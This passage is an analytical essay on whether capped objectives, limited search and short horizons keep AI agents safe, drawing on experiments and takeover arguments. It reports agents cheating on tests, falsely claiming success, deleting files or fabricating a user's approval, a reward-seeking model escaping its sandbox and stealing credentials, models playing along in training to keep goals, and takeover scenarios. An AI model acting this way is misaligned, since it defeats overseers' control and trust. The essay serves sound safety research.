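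A model may also measure time differently than its developers do. It might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks because training allows no more, but in deployment those clicks might be spread over several weeks. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes long-term goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it is limited to a particular span of calendar time.

A model might also start out with a tangle of impulses and later reflect on what it really wants, as some people do when they take up moral philosophy. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this comparison, because many people never reflect in this way and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

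However, training doesn't directly encourage a model to care about later events, and it penalizes a model that gives up reward now to influence them. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Even if the letter made a solution more likely, the model would earn no reward for it, so training would make such letters rarer.

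The gathering example shows how far this protection goes. Suppose developers train agents on 12-step episodes, in which working from the start earns 12 units and gathering first earns 10.

| Agent | During training | In a deployment of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wants units within 12 steps | Works and earns 12 | Works |
| Wants units over all time and expects to carry on after step 12 | Gathers and earns 10 | Training has probably changed its goal |
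| Wants units over all time and knows that training would change its goal | Works and earns 12 | Gathers |

Training can correct an agent that gathers resources too early, but it can't distinguish an agent with a short horizon from one that does its assigned task for now so that it can keep its long-term goal.

Carlsmith also considers whether training might create a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would play along and earn more reward. Training usually changes a network in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward. He compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in order to make him devoted to the distant future. A small adjustment seems unlikely to do it, and making the man plan a week further ahead might bring none of the benefits. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, since people have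 similarly doubted that eyes could evolve.

Developers can try to remove long-term goals by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more coins later, and training it to refuse. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method if they use it before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time may refuse the offer so that it can collect coins after training.

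## What do experiments with language models show?

BioBlue, the study in which models sometimes went far past their targets, is the most direct test so far of whether language models act on a limited objective in their instructions. It consists of four text simulations.

### Runaway consumption with a set point

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each simulation 10 times for 100 steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At every step, the model received a few numbers, replied with an amount to consume or harvest, and got a separate reward for each objective.

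| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes that regrow more slowly when fewer are left | Haiku took too many and GPT-4o mini too few |
| Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far too high |
| Divide 10 units a step between two goods, each worth less as its total grows | Both models often neglected one good |

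In the task with two levels, each level had a target of 100. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini kept one level close to its target and pushed the other to 10,984 above its target. Starting at step 31, it asked for 15 units of the second resource, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions it kept raising its request by 5 until it asked for 325 at step 99. In another run, the same model did well for 41 steps but finished 227 above one target. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually don't recover once this starts.

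The certainty argument doesn't explain these runs. The models received exact readings, had nothing to build or check, and were penalized for overshooting the target. The feedback also included an uncapped reward for consumption, so a model maximizing only that reward would have kept consuming. But supplies were unlimited, and such a model could have requested a million units at once. Adding 5 to each request looks more like continuing a number sequence.

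Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest this kind of repetition as one possible explanation. A language model predicts text from the text before it, so a long record of its own actions may come to influence it more than the original instructions. Other runs fit this explanation too. At the end of one potato run, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through requests for 2, 3 and 4 potatoes while the stock stayed at its maximum, which a maximizer would not do.

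They also suggest that training gives models a general habit of treating more as better, that it teaches them to add up rewards so that success on one objective makes up for neglect of another, and that long, monotonous exchanges disturb a model's internal state. They don't claim to know which explanation is right. Hiding the model's past actions could help to find out, since it needs only the current levels to do the task. If the runaway consumption stopped, repetition would be the likely cause. If it continued, a preference for more would become more plausible.

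The task with two goods is also easy to misread as showing excessive optimization. In one run, Haiku finished with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. If the reward for another unit is inversely proportional to the amount already collected, the next unit of the neglected good was worth about seven times as much. A competent maximizer would have switched to that good, so Haiku was optimizing badly. Its greedy behavior in the potato task might also come from a short planning horizon or a poor understanding of regrowth.

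The set-point runs therefore show that the goal governing a model's behaviour can differ from the bounded goal in its instructions. They don't show that set points are dangerous in an agent that really has them. We also can't estimate from these runs how often current models would fail, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out individual runs instead of reporting overall rates, and their February 2026 revision still covers only these two models from 2024.

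### Cheating for a pass mark

Programming tests provide evidence from much stronger models. Agents sometimes cheat on these tests, even though the objective is limited and the deadline is short. A program either passes or fails, a pass can't be improved, and the task ends when the agent submits.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with the following results across several experiments.

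| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The cap didn't help because it only removes any reason to want more than a pass, and these agents have no honest way to pass. If utility is 1 when the system accepts the program and 0 otherwise, honest work scores 0 and cheating scores 1. A satisficer with any threshold above zero would therefore also reject the honest plan. The deadline doesn't help either, because the cheat takes only a few lines of code.

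An agent whose utility function also rewards following the rules would report the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 runs where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Capped tasks therefore don't force models to cheat, and whether a model cheats depends on what it treats as success.

A teammate's cheat could influence an agent in two ways. It can affect the search by supplying a plan the agent might not have thought of, and the "accepted" label suggests that the plan is allowed or will succeed. Vaid partly separated these effects by showing agents the same code with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, compared with 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. In another experiment, with no label and no statement about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still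 copied the cheat they saw. Seeing a working method seems to matter a great deal, and approval adds to its effect. But approval might change an agent's beliefs about the rules without changing its goal.

The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

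Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in a Google DeepMind case study described in Import AI (2026), an agent found one on its own. A hundred agents worked together on 71 problems and correctly solved 37 in just under an hour. Then one of them discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. The agents had done much of the work honestly, but a finite list of problems still gave them a reason to use the flaw on the rest.

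Developers see the same behaviour during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports attempts to cheat separately from cheating that earned a reward. On a shared set of training environments, a classifier flagged recent models for trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 having the lowest rate. Successful cheating was much rarer. In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

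Tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface went worse. Some opened on a login screen, but the instructions didn't include a password. Training therefore rewarded guessing common passwords, and sometimes creating new access keys to get past the screen. When Anthropic later tested models on login screens in environments that hadn't had this flaw, every model tried to guess or find login details in every run. As with the faulty programming tests, the model had no permitted way to finish.

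Models cheat on open-ended scores too. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, describes a test in which the score depended on how much faster a program ran. Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the part being timed. We can't tell from these examples whether a cap makes cheating less common, because the capped and uncapped tasks differ in many other ways.

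### Reward within a single episode

A model can also do serious harm even if it has no goals about what happens after its current task. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. The model would take long sequences of harmful actions to earn reward. In a simulated security exercise, it broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and stole login details. It then attacked internal and third-party systems to get the answer key. In one simulation, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real.

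The researchers found no evidence that the model sought reward beyond the episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. It also appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. The version they started from never made an unauthorized attack in these simulations, so training on environments that rewarded cheating is a likely cause of the attacks.

This is strong evidence against relying on a short horizon alone. The model seems to have had a short horizon, but an episode was long enough to plan and carry out an attack. The short horizon may still have prevented something worse, since an agent that wanted reward in later episodes would have had more reason to protect itself and hide what it had done. Researchers would need to compare the model with a similar one that sought later reward to check this.

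### Stopping too soon

The certainty argument predicts endless checking when checks are free, but current agents often stop while a simple check would still reveal a mistake.

*RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on controlling robots. When they failed a task, Claude Code still claimed to have finished 82.1% of the time and Codex 70.9%. Of all Claude Code's claims to have finished, 26% were false. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh AI judge recognized about 70% of Claude Code's failures from the final images. If failures that ended in a false claim were as easy to see as the others, checking again would have shown that about 18% of all its claims were false (0.26 × 0.70). Yet Claude Code made about 70% of its claims without checking again.

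Some agents check their work, but inadequately. *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents could get the software from research papers running. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent chose to stop, not because it ran out of time or steps, and in 60 of those the agent reported success. All 12 of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures of this kind followed a meaningful check, but the check was too weak, looked at the wrong target or missed a requirement.

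*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs of Kimi K3, a language model, on command-line tasks. In three of them, the model noticed a discrepancy in its own work, attributed it to something else, such as a fault in its own test, and stopped. Each time, the model then failed one of the grader's tests on the discrepancy it had dismissed.

An agent that accurately judged and maximized its chance of success would have made many of these checks. But stopping early doesn't show that an agent has a modest goal. A maximizer might also stop if it wrongly believed it had succeeded, and so might an agent that cared only about producing a convincing final report. Telling the robot-controlling agent which actions had failed lowered the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75%, but didn't help the agent complete more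 tasks.

Researchers have measured needless checking much less. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes a "termination miss" among the errors it looks for in records of agents' behaviour, meaning that the agent gives its final answer and then keeps reasoning or using tools. The agent might be trying to make sure of its answer, or it might have lost track of having finished. The category covers both, so a count of termination misses wouldn't by itself measure how often agents act as the certainty argument predicts.

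### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also go too far before it finishes its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded actions that the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of login details. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of matched scenarios when the researchers removed that statement.

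The full benchmark had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents that act freely overstepped much more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Asking first is an externally imposed restriction on how the agent acts, and it seems to work without changing the goal.

These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026), a similar benchmark, devotes more of its runs to the combinations of agent and model most likely to overstep. It also counts every file added or deleted outside the expected result, even if the user wouldn't have minded.

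Overstepping is also different from seeking certainty. Deleting an old backup usually doesn't make the requested change more likely to work. An agent that does this may have misunderstood what the user wants, or may have a habit of tidying up. But some cases do look like an agent gathering resources for its task. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 could free up computing power for an experiment by deleting another job. The deletion required the user's explicit approval, so the model made up a quote from the user giving it.

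Anthropic's monitoring found models getting around restrictions in this way in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. In simulated tests, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a request for approval, but less likely to explore the limits of its permissions without a reason. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake. Even so, a finite task gave the model a use for more computing power.

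OpenAI has reported a large improvement on a test of this kind. The test used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The testers placed a second copy of the text in the software surrounding the exercise, where the agent had no permission to look. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that a model only pretending to be aligned could also pass, especially if it recognized the test. The result shows that a newer model can face a hard task without overstepping, but it doesn't show whether the model has a more modest goal, searches less widely for ways to win, or is better at noticing tests.

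### An experiment that would separate the limits

None of these studies varied the objective, the search and the horizon independently. BioBlue used different objectives but did not change the number of steps or the models' search. Vaid changed what agents saw but kept the pass mark the same. MONA's experiments shortened the horizon in training but did not test caps. Comparisons between commercial models also involve differences in size, training and much else.

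A more informative experiment could put a language model in charge of a simulated workshop for 200 steps. Its score would be the number of paperclips in a bin, and researchers would vary three things:

- The score either stops rising at 100 paperclips or has no cap.
- The model writes 20 plans and estimates the score of each. A separate program then carries out either the best plan or the first one with an estimated score of at least 95.
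- The score depends on the contents of the bin at either step 20 or step 200. The workshop keeps running until step 200 in both cases.

The workshop would also offer options that appeal to different agents. The model could recount the paperclips at no cost and replace any missing ones, buy extra wire, hire a guard against later thefts, or build a factory that produces nothing before step 50. If the program always picks the best plan and the model's goal matches the score, the theory predicts the following behaviour.

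| Score | Counted at step 20 | Counted at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 100 | Recounts until step 20 | Recounts and guards the bin |
| No cap | Buys wire and makes all it can | Builds the factory |

If the program takes the first good-enough plan instead of the best one, the result should depend on the order of the plans. Researchers could check this by shuffling them, which shouldn't change the result when the program picks the best plan. They would also have to give the model the same amount of time to think in every condition, because it already searches while it writes the plans.

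The three limits can be combined in eight ways, so the experiment would need 672 runs with 84 per combination, the number Vaid used in most conditions. Comparing the 336 runs that have a given limit with the 336 that don't would then show that limit's overall effect. If about 10% of runs involved something drastic, such as locking the owner out, a difference of about five percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

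BioBlue gives a reason to run the experiment in two versions. In the first, researchers would put the limits in the instructions. In the second, they would train separate copies of the model with the corresponding rewards and then change the workshop. A copy that had learned the capped goal shouldn't become more likely to choose the factory when the factory's output rises tenfold. But a copy that had only learned to avoid factories might start building something else that produced far more than 100 paperclips.

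The same workshop could test whether caps reduce cheating. Suppose the machine can make only 80 paperclips by step 20, and the score comes from a stock record that the model can edit but has been told not to. A false entry can gain at most 20 points with the cap, but there is no limit without it. Researchers could compare how often agents with and without the cap edit the record, then repeat the test with a machine that can make all 100 paperclips.

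## Where do published arguments pass from one limit to another?

Until an experiment separates the three limits, people have to argue from theory and from the behavior they happen to observe in agents. Many of their arguments start with a true claim about one limit and end with a claim about another.

### How to test an argument

A reader can test an argument that passes from one limit to another by identifying the limit in its premises and the limit in its conclusion, then imagining an agent that has the first but not the second. If the conclusion fails for that agent, the argument needs another premise.

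The claim that an AI won't do anything drastic because its only goal is to fill one cauldron relies on a limit on the AI's objective. But whether the AI does something drastic also depends on its search, specifically on whether it accepts only the most reliable plan. An AI with this same goal will flood the workshop if it maximizes the chance that the cauldron is filled.

With three limits, there are six such inferences.

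| From | To | Inference | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Search | It wants only one full cauldron, so it won't look for extreme plans. | The broomstick keeps pouring to raise its chance of success. |
| Objective | Horizon | It wants only one statue, so the next century doesn't matter to it. | An agent that wants one statue to stand for 500 years has a reason to guard it for 500 years. |
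| Search | Objective | It took the first good offer, so it wants no more. | Someone who sells a house for $300,000 would still have been glad of $400,000. |
| Search | Horizon | It considers only a few plans, so it cares only about the near future. | A forester picks the first decent planting plan for trees that will take 80 years to grow. |
| Horizon | Objective | It stops caring on Friday, so it will want only a modest amount. | A trader whose bonus depends on Friday's profits wants as much as possible by Friday. |
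| Horizon | Search | The job is short, so it won't try anything extreme. | A model trained to seek reward within one episode broke out of its sandbox to get it. |

Despite the counterexamples, the conclusions may still hold in some cases, for instance if the agent is too weak to find an extreme plan.

Pessimists can make the same mistake. They might conclude that limits are useless because a finite goal can still lead an agent to seize the planet. The premise is true of a maximizer with a limited objective, but it doesn't establish what happens if the agent's search is limited too.

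### A cauldron to fill by one o'clock

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives a good example of keeping the limits apart. The broomstick has to fill the cauldron before 1 pm, and its utility reaches the maximum of 1 once the cauldron is 90% full. Both its objective and its horizon are limited, but by the certainty argument, a maximizer with this goal still floods the workshop.

The goal then stays the same, but the search changes. The new broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It has no endless series of better and more laborious plans to pursue, so it can fill the cauldron and stop.

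Arbital doesn't conclude that the second broomstick is safe. The broomstick could still choose a plan that floods the workshop, since nothing forbids excess effort, and it could destroy the world after 1 pm. The change is only a first step, which makes other safety features more useful.

Even here the vocabulary is confusing. The cauldron's utility function is called a "satisficing utility function", although an agent that maximizes it is not a satisficer. Autonomy is separate from all three limits, but a commenter on the entry said that "task AI" makes people think of a system that can't act on its own, when it means a satisficing agent that may be fully autonomous.

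### "All it takes is one"

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss satisfaction and laziness separately. They take up the objective in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* and turn to effort in *Can we just make it lazy?*

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument about satisfaction with the desire for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling canisters. The wish to make the world better is much harder to satisfy, and someone with both desires is insatiable overall. They expect an AI to have a great many preferences, and argue that if even one of them never satiates, the AI will want all the universe's remaining resources for it.

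They offer two alternatives. The AI might have a goal that it is never certain it has achieved, or it might want to defend something until the end of time, in which case it would build defences against aliens who could arrive in millions of years. They introduce each possibility with the words "all it takes is one", but each involves a different part of the agent:

- A preference that never satiates is an unlimited objective.
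- A goal that the AI can't be certain of achieving may have a ceiling. It uses up the universe only if the AI's search keeps pursuing tiny gains in probability.
- Something to defend forever may also have a ceiling, but it requires an unlimited horizon. An AI that cared about its red car only until Friday would have no use for defences against distant aliens.

This supports their view that an AI is hard to satisfy, because a designer who closes off one possibility leaves the others open. It also means a remedy for one possibility may not work for the others.

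They are right that the sum of a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable. It is less clear how an AI would act on that sum, because its other preferences might oppose the expansion. An argument for catastrophe requires a stronger condition, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", in which the AI values some goal so much that a feasible amount of success outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

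His example of a harmless kind of misalignment is an AI that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. Suppose this desire is insatiable and adds 1 unit of utility each time the quantity of tea doubles, while disempowering humanity lowers the AI's utility by 1,000 units. The AI would need more than 1,000 doublings to make up for the loss, but even starting from a single atom, 266 doublings would use up the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If each galaxy's worth of tea added 1 unit instead, the desire would still be insatiable, but 1,001 galaxies would be enough to outweigh the loss.

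Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their AI wouldn't count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss. They compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone hates them, but people still destroy their habitat because they want land and wood. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes their argument depend on the AI's indifference to people at least as much as on its insatiability.

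Yudkowsky (2024) had made much the same point a year earlier in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Asking it to leave that gap is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily spend $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't want. Because the loss is so small, though, even a faint preference for sparing Earth could be enough for the AI to leave the gap.

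According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied. If an AI had 100 preferences and each had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable preference would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The same calculation applies to preferences that would protect people, but these are probably rarer because they are more specific. If each preference had a 0.01% chance of being protective, the chance of at least one protective preference would be only about 1%.

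### Finite but large

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that can be fully satisfied would probably be dangerous. It might want a whole galaxy, or only a few solar systems but strip Earth first because it starts there. It might also see people as competitors, or worry that they will build a rival AI.

The galaxy example shows that a finite goal can be unsafe, because finite goals can be enormous. But earlier on the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that could mostly satisfy its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. If that were all it wanted, it would have no need to strip the Earth. It might still fear a rival, but how much it did about that would depend on its horizon (how far ahead it looked) and its search (how small a risk it was willing to act on).

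The reassuring argument can be equally careful. Mallen's proposal at Redwood Research to satisfy an AI's cheap desires doesn't infer that an AI is safe because its desires are finite. He excludes desires that sound cheap but have a long horizon. For example, developers can easily give an AI a high score, but this won't satisfy an AI that wants scores because they lead to long-term power. Developers also can't guarantee that they will satisfy desires about distant places or the far future, since they don't control what happens there. Mallen expects that AIs with cheap unintended desires would still be likely to take control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity, so his claim is about AIs with limited abilities as well as limited desires.

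### Why a lazy AI might build a hard-working one

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that laziness isn't safe by describing a person who hates doing more work than necessary and sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind to do it all. A lazy AI could do the same, or it could "cure" its own laziness, "as long as there's a sufficiently lazy way to do so".

A lazy agent would build another mind to do its work only if that saved effort. Suppose it takes three hours of effort to paint a car and 1,000 hours to build a mind that paints cars. An agent with one car to paint will paint it itself. Building the mind saves effort only if the agent has at least 334 cars to paint.

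In the longer discussion, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, the servant does all the work "forever after", which gives the lazy person a long horizon. An equally lazy agent with a horizon of a single car has a reason not to build anything.

But the 1,000 hours would shrink as the agent became more capable. If it could build the mind in two hours, a single car would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, so they may be right that building the mind would be easy. The argument is much weaker for an agent about as capable as a person.

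They extend the argument to an AI that doesn't mind work but stops once the job is done. They say such an AI might find building a harder-working mind about as easy as doing the job itself. It would then be indifferent between the two plans, so its choice would depend on which plan it considered first, as with Armstrong's self-rewriting satisficer.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish laziness from being easily satisfied. They ask people who claim to have no vast ambitions to imagine a friendly genie that grants what they really want and truthfully lists the side effects of each wish. Anyone who could be talked into considering a wish to wipe out malaria has a large goal that they weren't pursuing because it took too much effort. This is a sound objection to inferring a modest goal from a modest search, though it doesn't show that every lazy agent has a large goal.

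Yudkowsky and Soares say that both the lazy person and the sum of preferences simplify their main argument, about which kinds of planning are simple and stable. They think a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that would push harder. They predict that penalizing an AI in training for working harder than a problem required would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail by the time the AI was capable enough to cure cancer.

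The SatisfIA project's algorithms show that programmers can write a planner that aims at a target without maximizing. But nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce such a planner, or that such a planner would not build a maximizer. The structural argument could be right, but the supplement supports it mainly by describing a recurring lesson of past research, without giving the evidence.

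### Trying hard and wanting a lot

In the 2024 essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky also asks why an AI would take all the Sun's energy instead of a few gigawatts. Part of his answer is that training AIs on hard problems teaches them to "go hard". His example is OpenAI's o1, which had to break into a program in a security test and retrieve hidden text. When the program failed to start, o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured service, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

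Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. One could build a version that gave away a pawn or two when a win was certain, but it wouldn't be simpler than Stockfish.

Both examples show a strong search in pursuit of a small goal. o1 needed one piece of text, and Stockfish tries to win one game. An agent with o1's tenacity and a small goal has little use for the Sun unless it also keeps trying to make sure that it has succeeded. To argue from tenacity that an AI would take the sunlight, Yudkowsky needs a claim about what AIs will want.

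He supplies one near the end. He argues that a utility function that covers the AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with an extra mechanism that limits it "over space and time and effort". If training produces a utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one probably lacks the mechanism, and the AI can always do slightly better on that piece by using more energy.

This reasoning may not apply equally to every limit. "The cauldron is full" is no more complicated than "as many cauldrons as possible are full", but "the cauldron is full until 1 pm" needs an extra phrase. Simplicity therefore seems to count against deadlines more than against ceilings, at least in English. Nobody knows how closely simplicity in English matches simplicity for a neural network.

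Yudkowsky separately argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another one. That is a claim about which AIs companies will build, so a limited agent's good behaviour doesn't refute it.

### Do current models stop because they are satisfied?

In February 2026, Jemal Young asked on the forum LessWrong what concrete mechanisms could give AI models open-ended goals. Young suggested, among other things, training on open-ended tasks and rewards that can grow without limit. Young thought it possible but very unlikely that a model trained on bounded tasks would acquire an open-ended goal by accident, since the goal would have to outperform simpler habits in training.

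Young ruled out uncertainty about success as a cause, arguing that current models are satisficers and don't seem to reason about how to remove the remaining uncertainty.

Uncertainty doesn't make a goal open-ended, but the certainty argument doesn't depend on that. The broomstick's goal is one full cauldron throughout, and only its actions are endless. Young's evidence is about how models search, so we can't tell from it whether their goals are limited.

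One commenter objected that a system can't be certain it has achieved its goal, and that many real training objectives have no clear end. Young answered that the idea of an AI becoming a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far". Young also pointed out that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine", but agreed that a goal of maximizing user engagement has no natural stopping point. The reply was that models stop mainly because of limited ability, since they lose track of what they are doing over long tasks and learn little along the way. On this view, a more capable model with today's values would behave like a maximizer.

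Another commenter expected people to ask for open-ended behaviour directly, by telling a capable AI to take whatever actions would make things go well for them. The commenter also thought it unnatural for a capable mind not to care about things broadly, and gave the example of a person who learns that our world is a simulation. That person would want the computer running it to stay on, even though nothing in evolution or their own life had trained them to care about it.

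This is a good reason to expect preferences to extend beyond the situations that produced them. The commenter also concluded that capable minds will do ambitious things, but that doesn't follow from this alone. A mind can slightly prefer one distant outcome to another and never act on it, if it stops searching once it finds a good enough option or if the drawbacks of acting outweigh the preference.

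A model may stop because of a limited goal, a limited search or a mistaken belief that the work is finished. Even o1's tenacity is compatible with Young's view. A satisficer that requires a 95% chance of success rejects every plan that falls short, so it can work very hard while something blocks it and then stop once it seems to have succeeded. The security test therefore doesn't show that o1 was a maximizer, and models that stop may still be harmful.

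Researchers could learn more by asking a model how likely its finished work is to be wrong and then offering it a check with no downside. If it answered honestly that the chance was 10% and declined the check, it wouldn't be maximizing its chance of success. If it said zero and was wrong, the problem might be a lack of ability. Researchers could repeat the test on successive models with the same instructions. If the commenter is right, more capable models would check more, even when little doubt remained.

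### Broadly scoped goals

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines "broadly-scoped goals" as goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations. A goal can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others.

| Goal | Broad in | What power would be useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one statue standing for 500 years | Time | Guarding the statue for 500 years |
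| Make as many paperclips as possible by Friday | Scale | Getting wire and machines before Friday |
| Answer a question in any language within a minute | Range of situations | Very little after the minute is over |

The single term is harmless when an argument is about goals that are broad in every way, or when the writer specifies which kind of breadth the argument depends on. Ngo and colleagues contrast broad goals with fetching coffee, an example from Russell, who observed that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. They say that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching agent only until the job is done, whereas an agent with broader goals could use power on a larger scale and for longer.

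That comparison is reasonable, but even the coffee example moves from a limited objective to a limited time horizon. Without a deadline, a maximizer might have an incentive to survive so that it can check or guard the coffee, as in Gallow's example of the quart of milk. Young makes the same move in arguing that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has achieved its main goal.

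The term causes trouble when people use evidence for one kind of breadth to support a conclusion about another. Ngo and colleagues' main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then also followed them in French. This shows that what a model learns can extend to new situations, but not that the model cares about the distant future.

Ngo and colleagues do have separate evidence about time horizons. They cite models that solve longer problems than those they saw in training. A 2025 update adds an experiment in which Claude models planned beyond the current episode to keep training from changing their goals. This experiment is much more relevant to long horizons, because a model can solve a long problem without caring about anything that happens afterwards.

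They also suggest how a goal could become broader in several ways at once. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek the approval of millions of strangers or of future generations. Large scale and long duration will therefore plausibly often go together, but a reader can't infer one from the other in a particular system.

The word "ambitious" can cause similar confusion. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the risk of accidentally training AIs to deceive. He expected developers to train AIs on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. By default, he said, such an AI would learn to get as much reward as possible within that time. He contrasted this with the "ambitious misaligned goal" that would give an AI a reason to take over the world, which he thought would need a much longer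 horizon.

Shah's premise limits the time horizon, but an AI that wants as much reward as possible within a week still has an open-ended objective. It could do a lot of damage in a week if it were fast enough. Shah's conclusion is more plausible for a world takeover, which would probably take longer. He also considers it plausible, but not the default prediction, that goals learned on short tasks would generalize to longer ones. Carlsmith examined the same possibility for training episodes.

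Young later compared Shah's remark with OpenAI's July 2026 statement that long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. Young wondered whether OpenAI was also training models on tasks longer than a week, and whether that would change Shah's prediction. It might, but we can't infer how long a model's training tasks were from how long it runs in deployment, and we can't infer from either length how far into the future its goals extend.
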